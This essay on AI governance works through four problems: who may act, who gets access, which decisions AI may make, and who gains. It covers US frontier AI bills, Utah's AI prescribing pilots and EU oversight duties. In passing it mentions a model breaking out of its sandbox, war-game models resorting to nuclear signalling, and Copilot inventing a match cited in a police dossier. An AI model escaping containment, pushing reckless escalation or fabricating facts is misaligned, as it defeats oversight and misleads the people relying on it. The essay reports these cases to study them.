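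It makes more sense as a recommendation. A regulator can bind every company in its territory, so a customer refused by one company cannot simply go to a less careful one. It can also impose penalties heavier than a closed account and hear complaints from people refused access. Companies profit from selling access and can refuse it to competitors. Anthropic argues for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, though it made this argument just after an order that applied only to Anthropic.

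Members of the US Congress have proposed three measures to regulate frontier models, none of which was law as of 5 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists that version as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Under the July text, a new office would license outside organisations to assess developers, and the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or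 restrict training and deployment, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. The text also treated unauthorised access to a model's weights as a "critical safety incident" even if no harm followed, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the July bill would override state safeguards. Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer reports that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, and that the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

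Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it the closest of the three to a licensing system. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

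These proposals mainly concern whether a company may release a model, while Access concerns who may use it. Under the July version of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), safeguards were acceptable if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. But the same model can pass that test when only a vetted laboratory can use it and fail when anyone can. A regulator applying the test would therefore have to specify the users as well as the model, and would soon need something like the verification schemes that the companies already run.

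To use the power to block a release well, a regulator also needs to be able to evaluate the model. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed an earlier kind of proposal, which would have required the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not have stopped a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could have gone ahead. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. The new proposals add the power to block a release, but not necessarily the staff and tools to evaluate models. CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), while Britain has put £360 million into its AI Security Institute. The British figure seems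 to be a total rather than an annual budget, but the gap is still large.

Even with money and legal powers, regulators could not control open-weight models, because copies can cross borders in minutes. A regulator can act decisively only before publication, and only against developers in its jurisdiction. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* noted that, just as the American export ban ended, a Chinese model matched a top American one on key cybersecurity benchmarks. If developers release such models with open weights, restrictions on American services will not protect anyone from the same capabilities in those models.

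Restricting access can still help defenders, because those who get a model first can repair their software before attackers have anything comparable. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find flaws in its Firefox browser, and one of its engineers told Anthropic that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs. But defenders have to repeat the work with each new model. Mythos 5.2, for example, roughly doubled its predecessor's results in Mozilla's scans. Biological defences take longer. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which also has access to GPT-Rosalind, is trying to cut the time needed to develop a vaccine against a new threat to 100 days, and manufacturers would still have to produce and distribute it afterwards.

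## Authority: which decisions may be handed to an AI system

Authority is the problem of which judgements people may hand to an AI system. It is separate from Action, which concerns whether people can stop the system, and Access, which concerns who may use it. For example, a hospital could have permission to use a diagnostic model and be able to switch it off at any moment, but the model's recommendations might still determine the patients' treatment because the doctors approve all of them.

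The Brighter Side of News reports two cases from the article, one in which a model effectively decides on a clinical treatment and one in which it effectively decides on a military escalation, both without meaningful human review. A model can effectively make a decision even when a person signs off on it. One way to tell whether this has happened in the clinical case is to ask whether the doctor would have approved a bad recommendation as readily as a good one. If so, the model made the decision.

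Prakash and van der Linde hold that even a reliable model can raise this problem. That is plausible, because choosing a treatment usually involves more than predicting what will work. Someone also has to judge how much discomfort or risk is worth accepting for a better chance of recovery, and a patient who is harmed needs a person who can explain the choice and take responsibility for it.

There is also a serious argument against always giving doctors the final say. If a model makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, a doctor who overrules it will sometimes hurt the patient, and where doctors are scarce, requiring one to review every case may leave some people untreated. Authority is best understood as a question that somebody must answer for each kind of decision, and its definition does not require a human to make every decision.

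### What makes human review meaningful

A reviewer needs time, information, competence and the power to overrule the model. The review can fail if any one of these is missing.

Time is the easiest to measure. A doctor who has to approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. That may be enough to notice that the patient is allergic to the proposed drug, but not to reconsider the diagnosis.

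Information matters because someone who sees only a model's conclusion can judge whether it sounds plausible, but not whether it is right. West Midlands Police, an English force, learned this after banning supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match in Birmingham in November 2025. Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* describes Sir Andy Cooke's January 2026 interim report on the decision. Cooke found that the force's intelligence mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United, which Microsoft's Copilot had invented. The claim ended up in the dossier because it sounded like ordinary police intelligence, although an old fixture list would have exposed the mistake.

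The invented match was one detail among many, and Cooke had other concerns about the dossier, so the ban might have gone ahead without it. A single case also cannot show how often people miss such errors. But it does show that a senior person can be held accountable for a failure even though nobody caught the error in time. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in the chief constable, who announced his retirement two days later.

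An expert in a task may not be good at supervising an AI that performs it, because the two jobs are different. Kate Jones, who heads the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a body through which British regulators work together, warned against assuming otherwise in a speech covered by Mondaq's *AI Governance*. A radiologist reading a scan forms an opinion from scratch, but one supervising a model looks for rare mistakes in work that is usually correct and always well presented.

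Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The European Union's AI Act names it in its rules on human oversight, which the European Commission reproduces on its page *Article 14*. Under these rules, developers of certain high-risk systems must enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of the bias. Awareness does not always prevent it, since a tired reviewer can know about automation bias and still click "approve".

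The power to overrule a model depends partly on software. Under the same article, overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, decide not to use the system in a particular case, and stop it safely. The power also depends on how the institution treats people who use it. If nurses have to write a justification every time they disagree with the model but not when they agree, they will soon learn to agree.

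### Review that exists only on paper

The two researchers warn that procedural review can create a false appearance of accountability. This warning applies to individual decisions as much as to the company-wide controls in the White House Accord. They treat the problem as a severe form of governance mismatch, their term for a measure that addresses a different problem from the one at issue. An institution with a nominal reviewer can be worse off than one with none, because patients and managers relax in the belief that someone is checking, and the reviewer gets the blame for decisions that he or she had no real chance to change.

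Organisations can easily end up with human review that exists only on paper without intending to. IAPP, a professional association for specialists in privacy and AI governance, finds that organisations preparing for the European rules often cite an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. A chart can identify the person responsible, but not whether that person had time to read the cases or has ever rejected one.

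Records of what reviewers did would be better evidence, but they can mislead too. Suppose that reviewers at an insurance company approved 99.5% of a model's recommendations last year. That rate could mean that the model is excellent or that the reviewers have stopped reading. To find out, the company could add recommendations that it knows to be wrong to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If they miss 14 out of 20, the high approval rate is little evidence that the model is good, because the reviewers approve most bad recommendations too.

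### Utah's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a pilot in Utah in which its AI prescribes acne medicine. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), patients scan their faces with an app and fill in a medical history. The software then grades how severe the acne is, considers the medical history in choosing a medicine, and orders it from a pharmacy. Normally only doctors, physician assistants and some nurse practitioners can prescribe drugs, but Utah waived that requirement for one year and may extend the waiver by two more.

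Utah lets the AI choose from only eight creams and gels. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the system may treat only adults with mild to moderate acne. The pilot excludes oral drugs and isotretinoin, a strong acne medicine, as well as patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems.

Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. HealthDay and Cybernews supply the details:

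| Patients | Who issues the prescription | What physicians do | Earliest point at which a physician can catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | The AI proposes it and physicians release it | Two physicians licensed in Utah review every prescription | Before the pharmacy receives it |
| 101 to 500 | The AI | A physician reviews every prescription in a weekly check | Up to a week after the AI has sent it |
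| 501 onwards | The AI | A physician spot-checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month | Up to a month after the AI has sent it, if the prescription is in the sample |

The boundaries are approximate. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told the broadcaster KSL that the middle stage would cover about 500 patients instead of 400 (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

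Nolla's founder, Luis Wenus, announced on launch day that "Our AI can now make that prescribing decision itself" (quoted in The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*). This was premature, because for the first 100 patients, physicians can still refuse a prescription before anyone fills it. They therefore keep the decision as long as they examine each case properly.

Utah lets the AI make the decision from the 101st patient onward. A patient may then have been using the cream for several days before a physician looks at the case. The physician can still contact the patient and change the treatment, which is valuable, but the AI has already made the original decision.

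The change at the 501st patient differs in kind, because from then on up to nine in ten prescriptions will go out without any physician ever seeing them. Nolla and the state can use the monthly sample to estimate how well the system performs on average, but a patient whose prescription falls outside the sample has to rely on other safeguards. According to KSL, patients check in weekly, those who do not improve go to a human clinician, and clinicians are available online around the clock. Nolla must also report adverse events to the state within 24 hours. Except for the routine check-ins, these safeguards take effect only after somebody has noticed a problem.

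The early stages can expose common faults but will probably miss rare ones. If physicians find no serious error among the first *n* patients, there is about 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 3/*n*, which is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. An AI that makes a serious error once in every 1,000 prescriptions has about a 90% chance of making none among the first 100 patients, and about a 61% chance among the first 500. These figures assume that the physicians recognise every error they see. Fadul points out that the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, which could reveal rarer faults, depending on how closely those cases resembled real patients.

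Rare errors matter less here than for most drugs. Wenus told the Los Angeles Times that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and pharmacies already sell some of the medicines without a prescription. If the state applied the same timetable to blood thinners, an error that affects one patient in a thousand could go unnoticed in the first 500 and later kill someone.

Nolla also has to tell the state how often the AI and the reviewing physicians agree. If physicians see the AI's choice before making their own, they may go along with it, and the agreement rate would then partly measure automation bias. The rate would be more informative if physicians first chose a treatment from the photographs and history alone, and Nolla then compared their choices with the AI's.

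Utah set minimum agreement rates for a similar pilot with Legion, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Physicians review the first 250 requests in advance, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires them to agree with the AI in more than 98% of cases. They review the next 1,000 requests afterwards, and the required agreement rate rises to more than 99%. Legion is therefore allowed at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. These thresholds improve on a simple count of requests because they make looser oversight conditional on results. But a disagreement over a harmless detail counts the same as one over a dangerous interaction, so the state also needs to look at what the disagreements were about.

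The acne pilot's benefits are real but smaller than talk of AI doctors suggests. The app costs about $5 a month, plus about $50 a month for custom-mixed medicines, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. Fadul argues that dermatologists who see fewer simple acne cases will have more time for melanoma. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied that an AI practising medicine alone should have to meet the same high standards as a human, and he doubts that such systems can.

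On balance, Utah has chosen a reasonable judgement to delegate. People decided in advance which drugs the AI may choose and which patients it must turn away, its mistakes should mostly be reversible, and the state has been open about what it is doing. However, Wenus said that every prescription will still carry a clinician's name even though no person writes the prescription, which undermines that openness. A pharmacist could reasonably assume that the clinician chose the medicine, but after the 500th patient, the clinician may never have seen the case. Prakash and van der Linde warn about almost exactly this appearance of accountability. Utah could remove it by requiring a label stating that an AI chose the medicine.

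### Military escalation

A commander deciding whether to escalate a conflict has much less time than a dermatologist and cannot take the decision back. The commander may also have no independent information. If a model has sorted the satellite images, estimated the enemy's intentions and listed the options, a commander who picks from that list is reviewing the model's conclusions with evidence the model selected. The commander would still have formal command, but the model's description of the situation might already have determined the decision.

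To support this concern, Prakash and van der Linde cite simulated war games in which current AI models frequently resorted to nuclear signalling, meaning threats or visible preparations that show an opponent that a state is willing to use nuclear weapons. According to The Brighter Side of News, they caution in the article that the games do not show that AI would choose nuclear war.

The caution is justified because governments often signal in the hope of avoiding a fight, so a model's threats in a game do not necessarily show that it would attack. The model also faces no real casualties, and its behaviour can depend heavily on the role and rules it is given. For Authority, games in which models make the moves can show what a model would recommend, but not whether a human commander would notice and reject a reckless recommendation. To test this, researchers would need to put officers under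 realistic time pressure, give them good and bad advice from a model, and record which advice they followed.

States have set at least one limit on which decisions AI may make. In November 2024, the United States and China agreed that nobody should delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, according to an opinion article published by the Dutch broadcaster BNNVARA. The article cites the agreement as a precedent for cooperation on AI safety, since the two countries remained rivals but still found a danger that both wanted to avoid.

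The agreement is a rare example of governments answering the question of Authority directly, by naming a judgement that must stay with people. It covers only a small part of the problem, because most military escalation involves conventional weapons. Even in a nuclear crisis, a president could make the final decision personally but rely on a model's false report of incoming missiles. Other countries would also find it difficult to verify compliance, because they could not tell whether a human was making a real choice or always following the model.

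### Deploying institutions as enforcers

Prakash and van der Linde make the institutions that deploy an AI system responsible for Authority. A hospital, school or army knows where a model's output enters its work, and it decides how many people review that output and how much time they get. The developer of a general-purpose model usually knows none of this. The European Union's AI Act is a good test of this idea because it gives duties to "deployers", the organisations that use a system, as well as to "providers", which develop it and put it on the market.

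The act applies these duties to systems that it classifies as high-risk. In education, FE News' *The EU AI Act* explains that these include systems used to decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned and assess the level at which somebody should study. An AI that drafts practice questions would not normally qualify. This distinction fits the concept of Authority well because it depends on how the output can affect a person's life.

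According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduces the duties of deployers as they stood before amendments in July 2026, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months
- suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk
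- tell people when certain systems make decisions about them or help to make them.

Together with the requirements that Article 14 places on providers, these duties cover three of the conditions for meaningful review quite well: information, competence and the power to overrule. They don't explicitly cover another condition, time. Neither article sets a minimum review time, although "necessary support" could arguably include enough hours to do the job. A deployer could appoint a qualified person with full authority, give that person 400 cases a day and claim to have followed the text.

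The two articles also show that deployers cannot enforce Authority on their own. A school can train its staff to question a model's output, but the staff cannot reverse a decision if the software offers no way to do so. This is why the act requires providers to build the means of oversight into the system or to specify measures for the deployer to take.

The EU's AI Act mostly lets deployers choose which judgements they delegate, provided that they oversee the result. It sets firmer limits on remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Deployers may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate. Police who use such a system on recorded material may not take a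 decision that harms somebody's legal position based solely on its output.

Ofqual, the exam regulator in England, has set a similar limit. Under a policy published in July 2026, AI cannot be the sole marker of assessments that count towards regulated qualifications. Ofqual decides which judgement must stay with people, and schools and exam boards carry out that decision. Prakash and van der Linde's assignment fits the daily work of oversight better than it fits the choice of where to set the limit.

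Outsiders have good reason to set some limits, because a deployer with a conflict of interest is a poor judge of how much review it needs. Institutions often buy AI to save staff time, and meaningful review takes staff time. The conflict is even plainer in Utah, where Nolla built the AI, runs the service and earns money from each subscriber.

Utah's experience suggests that professional bodies can help. In January 2026 the state allowed another company, Doctronic, to use AI to renew prescriptions. The program covers 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes, hypertension and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, an article first published in JAMA Health Forum.

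According to the same 2026 article, human physicians were to review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the programme in a letter to the state that April. It said nobody had consulted it and warned that the pilot put residents at risk, HealthDay reports. The state kept the programme but dropped two drugs from the list, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) promised to involve the board more in vetting and oversight.

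Nolla met the board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews, which makes them somewhat independent of the company. The courts provide another check, at least in the Legion pilot, where the state suspended some of its licensing enforcement but patients can still sue if they are harmed.

The European duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as those in education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their designs change significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities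 must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also softened a general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, and now must take measures to support that understanding.

The act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the second of the researchers' own cases, an army deploys the system, so European law on AI does not require the army to have any human review. Outsiders can also seldom inspect its decisions.

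## Allocation: who gains, who pays and who holds power

Allocation is the problem of who receives the benefits of AI, who bears its burdens and who holds the power that comes with it. The other three problems can arise with a single system, such as a model that breaks out of its sandbox. Allocation problems usually arise from the combined effect of many systems, even if none of them is faulty.

Benefits include profits, wages, lower prices and better services, while burdens include lost jobs and higher bills. Power here means the ability to set the terms on which other people get something they need. Somebody can benefit without having power. For example, a person who uses a free chatbot every day gains from it but has no influence over what the company will charge next year.

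According to The Brighter Side of News, Prakash and van der Linde argue that deployments may each be defensible but together concentrate economic power or burden people who have no say.

Suppose, for example, that 40 small accountancy firms each replace a junior bookkeeper, who costs £30,000 a year, with an AI service that costs £10,000. The service is accurate, an accountant reviews its work properly, and nobody could do serious harm with it, so it raises no problem of Action, Authority or Access. Together the firms save £800,000 a year and the provider takes in £400,000.

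Because the firms no longer hire juniors, the local college closes its bookkeeping course. A few years later, the provider raises its price to £25,000. That is still less than a bookkeeper would cost, if a firm could find one, so all 40 pay. The provider now takes in £1 million a year, and the firms' combined saving has fallen to £200,000. School-leavers have lost a way into the profession, and people who live near the provider's data centre may be paying more for electricity. Neither group had any part in the 40 purchases, and an inspector who examined each one separately would have found nothing wrong.

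### Benefits: growth and share prices

The AI boom has brought modest gains to the American economy so far. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's large economic model to estimate how the economy would have fared without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, building and equipping data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%. Together with the accompanying rise in share prices, it had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

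The first figure is small because, although spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, about 1 percentage point of that went on imports. Foreign manufacturers therefore received much of the immediate benefit. In a later discussion with Furman, the economist Paul Krugman suggested that Taiwan and Korea would bear most of the effect of any fall in this spending, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs*.

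The rise in share prices was uneven too. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT launched. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026) reports that higher-income Americans who invested in AI shares have become much wealthier and driven an increase in spending. But many people own shares in the seven companies, some through pension funds, so the companies' share of the market measures concentration among firms better than concentration among people.

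Furman describes the simulation as "just one model". It also leaves out any productivity gains, and he finds the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". The main difficulty for Allocation is that GDP is a total, so it would rise by the same 0.6% whether every household gained equally or a few thousand investors received all of the gain.

### Burdens: jobs, prices and borrowing

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI, and estimates that data centres have raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, sets the two figures side by side, but they measure different things, so subtracting one from the other does not show that AI has created 111,000 extra jobs.

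IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) explains why it would be a mistake to net the layoffs against the construction jobs. The layoffs run from May 2023 to October 2026, while the construction estimate starts in 2022. The layoff count includes announced cuts that companies may not have made, and excludes jobs they eliminated by not replacing people who left. It is also unclear how long the construction jobs will last. Even a correct net figure would be of little use for judging Allocation, because a graphic designer who loses a job in Chicago cannot easily become an electrician on a building site in Texas.

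Companies' explanations for layoffs also vary widely from month to month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI's usefulness cannot have fallen and recovered that quickly, so the monthly figures probably reflect the timing of a few large announcements and which causes companies choose to cite.

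A survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, produced less alarming results. It covered more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries and was published on 1 December 2026. According to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026), 11% of firms that use AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12% of firms that do not, and 39% of the firms that use AI had grown. Only 9% of the AI-using firms that made cuts said AI had played an important part. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of AI, because firms that adopt it may already have been growing faster.

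The burden is small overall but uneven. Among employers that gave AI some role in their cuts, 47% said inexperienced staff had suffered more, and 9% said the opposite. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also finds small and mixed effects overall but some effect on people early in their careers. Goldman Sachs estimates that employment in American call centres is 39% below its trend.

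Older workers seem to have a different problem. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers aged 35 and over are affected most, with job searches lasting about five weeks longer. The two findings are compatible, since young people may be more likely to lose a job, or never get one, while older people find it harder to recover. Governments would need different measures to help each group.

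Some of the burden falls on people who may never have used AI or worked for a company that does. Furman points out that the boom arrived when the American economy was already near full employment. Extra demand then leads the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates higher, which makes it more expensive to build or buy a house. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips and other goods, and that AI-linked price rises have been large enough to raise headline inflation. The two researchers' phrase about people with no say fits these costs better than it fits layoffs, because a family with a more expensive mortgage has no employer, union or supplier to complain to.

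These people can still vote. Data centres became an issue in the American midterm elections of November 2026, and CBS News reports that economists and investors expect the Democrats' victories to make data centres slower and more expensive to build.

### Power: who has the computing capacity

Computing capacity is one of the few forms of power over AI that researchers can measure. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity shipped since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

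Many people still quote an older split. The opinion article on BNNVARA, for example, gives the United States about 75%, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The first two figures match Epoch AI's estimate of the performance of large AI chip clusters as of May 2025. The newer estimate relies on customs and production data, so the difference does not show that China has lost ground.

Smuggling makes China's share uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, into the country by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median figure would be roughly a third of China's total capacity.

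Ownership is concentrated among firms as well as countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. These figures track ownership rather than use, and companies often rent out the chips they own. Epoch AI also assigns ownership informally when several investors share a data centre.

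OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so these five leading developers were using about 6.1 million, or a little over a third. The rest serves other purposes, such as choosing which advertisements people see.

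Each of these companies also depends on others. OpenAI rents computing power from Microsoft and Oracle, which both buy chips from Nvidia. Nvidia designs the chips but relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, so by that measure Taiwan has more power over AI than any American laboratory. Because several companies in this chain could each delay the rest, no single percentage can measure how power is divided among them.

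A company with a large share of the chips cannot necessarily charge what it likes. In *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (Krugman, 2026), Furman doubts that any AI company will dominate as Google dominates internet search, because people can switch between models so easily. Claude will even help a customer who complains about the bill move to ChatGPT. If Furman is right, the provider in the bookkeeping example could not have raised its price to £25,000, because the accountants would have switched to a competitor.

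That is a serious argument against the two researchers' fear of concentration, but it applies better to chatbots than to services that businesses have built into their daily work. An accountancy firm that switched would have to move years of client records and check that the new service handled them correctly. Competition between developers also doesn't displace the companies that own the chips, since a customer who moves from ChatGPT to Claude may only be moving from Microsoft's data centres to Amazon's.

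### Unequal access to agents

Computing capacity affects most people only through how someone uses it. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, examine what happens when some people and organisations have much better AI agents than others. They argue that agents differ from earlier tools because an agent acts on its owner's behalf. A spreadsheet can help a negotiator prepare, but an agent can negotiate in thousands of places at once against other people's agents.

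They divide the inequality into three dimensions. The table applies these to an invented case of a tenant negotiating a lease with a large property company.

| Dimension | What differs between people | In the lease negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Whether they can use an agent at all | The company has an agent and the tenant has none |
| Quality | Intelligence, speed, reliability, tools and disposition | The tenant's free agent misses a clause that the company's agent wrote to be easy to miss |
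| Quantity | How many agents they can run at once | The company's 500 agents compare every lease in the city before making an offer |

Differences in the number and quality of agents compound, so a company with many good agents has a larger advantage over a person with one poor agent than either difference alone suggests. Even if everyone had the same agents, results could still differ because some people are better at using them.

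Sharp and colleagues connect this to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that justice depends on the distribution of "primary goods", such as income, that help people pursue almost any aim. If agents become as broadly useful, their distribution also becomes a question of justice. The press account of the Four As does not include this reason to care about Allocation.

Agents could also reduce inequality. A public agent could fill in benefit forms for people who now give up on them, and a small company could use agents to do work that once needed a large staff. Several studies of earlier AI tools found that the least experienced workers gained most. It is unclear whether this would continue when an agent does the whole task and there is no inexperienced worker left to help.

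The categories of availability, quality and quantity are narrower than Allocation. They cover inequality in having and using agents, while Allocation also covers harm to people whom having an agent would not help, such as the school-leavers in the bookkeeping example. The concern under availability is that useful capabilities will fail to reach people who should have them, which is the reverse of the concern under Access. A government that gave every citizen an agent would improve availability but could still leave large gaps in quality and quantity.

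The narrower categories are easier to apply. A statistical office could count the households that have an agent, test how well the free ones negotiate, and record how many agents large companies run. Almost nobody had done this when Sharp and colleagues wrote in October 2025, and they call for such measurements before governments intervene. Their paper is mainly an argument about what could happen, and most of its claims about agents competing with one another still need evidence.

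### Governments as enforcers

Prakash and van der Linde make governments responsible for Allocation, the most natural of their four assignments. Only a government can tax one group to compensate another, and no company has a reason to correct a distribution that favours it. However, a government's tools mostly work within its own borders.

Using tax to compensate workers who lose from AI is harder when the gains fall in another country. Suppose an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with an AI service. The bank and the AI company gain in the United States, and the workers in the Philippines lose their jobs. The Philippine government has no extra profits to tax, and the American government has little reason to compensate people who cannot vote in its elections.

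Competition law can stop companies from dividing up a market or buying their rivals. But a company that becomes dominant by buying more chips than its competitors may not have broken any law. A small country's competition authority would also struggle to break up an American company, and the company might withdraw its service if the authority imposed heavy obligations.

Public investment can add to the concentration it is supposed to reduce. In *Code Dependency*, Shearer and Davies (2026) criticise the British government's AI plan of January 2025 for this reason. They fear the state will in effect subsidise private companies without demanding "reciprocal rights, stakes or benefits in return". They would make access to public computing capacity conditional on, for example, an ownership stake or open-sourcing a model, and would favour universities, non-profit organisations and small companies.

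According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the AI Biosecurity Lab is part of a £165 million national initiative. The lab illustrates the risk because so much of its support comes as credits for the companies' own products. Credits may be the quickest way to get useful research done. But scientists who build their methods around those products will find it harder to stop using them when the credits run out, which is how the accountants got into difficulty.

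Procurement gives a government more leverage, since any AI company would want a national health service as a customer. The health service could insist on the right to move its records to a competitor, or on a limit to future price rises. These terms would protect the health service but not the 40 accountancy firms. If the government chose one supplier for everybody, it could also create the dependence it wanted to avoid. Sharp and colleagues raise this danger about public schemes to provide agents.

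Governments could try to overcome the limits of their borders by acting together. The article on BNNVARA proposes that countries without enough computing capacity to build frontier models pool their money, computers and expertise, in what some call a CERN for AI, after the European physics laboratory. This would address how power is distributed among countries, but not within them.

The main diplomatic effort so far is Burnham's "Manchester compact" on AI, which he wants the G20 to sign in November 2027. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) lists his four guardrails: human control, transparency from developers, independent oversight, and keeping the technology away from "bad actors". These correspond mainly to Action and Access, and none concerns who gains or who pays. This could change during the year of negotiation ahead.

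Another problem is that a government with the power to act may benefit from the concentration. The United States has most of the chips and leading companies. In Furman's simulation, if the data-centre boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, American growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year. A president who taxed or broke up the leading companies would risk some of that loss before the next election and would also face accusations of helping China. The economist Allison Schrager told CBS News that "our economy is leveraged on this idea that AI will make us rich".

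Governments can still enforce rules despite this conflict of interest. They also benefit from banks and oil companies, yet they tax and regulate them, though often less than critics would like. Public opposition can also change how governments weigh their interests, as the midterm elections showed. But the conflict is strongest in the country with the most leverage over the companies, and a country such as the Philippines, which might have more reason to object, has very little leverage. An ownership stake of the kind Shearer and Davies suggest would share the profits more widely but could make the conflict worse, because the state would lose money whenever it regulated the company strictly.

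### Whether Allocation can guide a decision

Almost every policy changes who gains and who pays. Access restrictions, or safety rules that only large companies can afford, can concentrate power, but so can changes to planning law or interest rates. A critic could reasonably say that Allocation is too broad to guide decisions, because it includes lost jobs, mortgage costs, share prices and Taiwanese chip factories.

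Allocation also lacks a standard of success. People can broadly agree that an agent should stop when its operators tell it to, but they disagree about what a fair distribution would be. Sharp and colleagues point out that societies already tolerate large differences in access to lawyers and financial advisers. Someone who accepts those differences might also accept similar differences in access to agents, and the definition of Allocation contains no argument against that view.

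The best reply is that the category becomes useful once a government applies its three parts separately to a particular case. In the bookkeeping example, the provider has power because firms find it hard to leave, so the remedy is a rule that lets them transfer their records to a competitor. The burden falls on school-leavers, and the government could pay for another route into accountancy for them. The provider gains extra profit, which the government could tax if it has jurisdiction over the provider. An official who thought only about "the impact of AI" might have chosen the tax and left the firms as dependent as before.

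This reply answers the complaint about breadth better than the complaint about fairness. The official would know which remedies to consider but not how much to spend on the school-leavers, or whether the accountants' savings justify the loss of their jobs. Voters and legislatures settle similar questions about pensions and schools without agreeing on a theory of justice. They could do the same for AI if the people who lose out can vote for the government that decides.

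## Whether the four problems are separate, and how fixing one can worsen another

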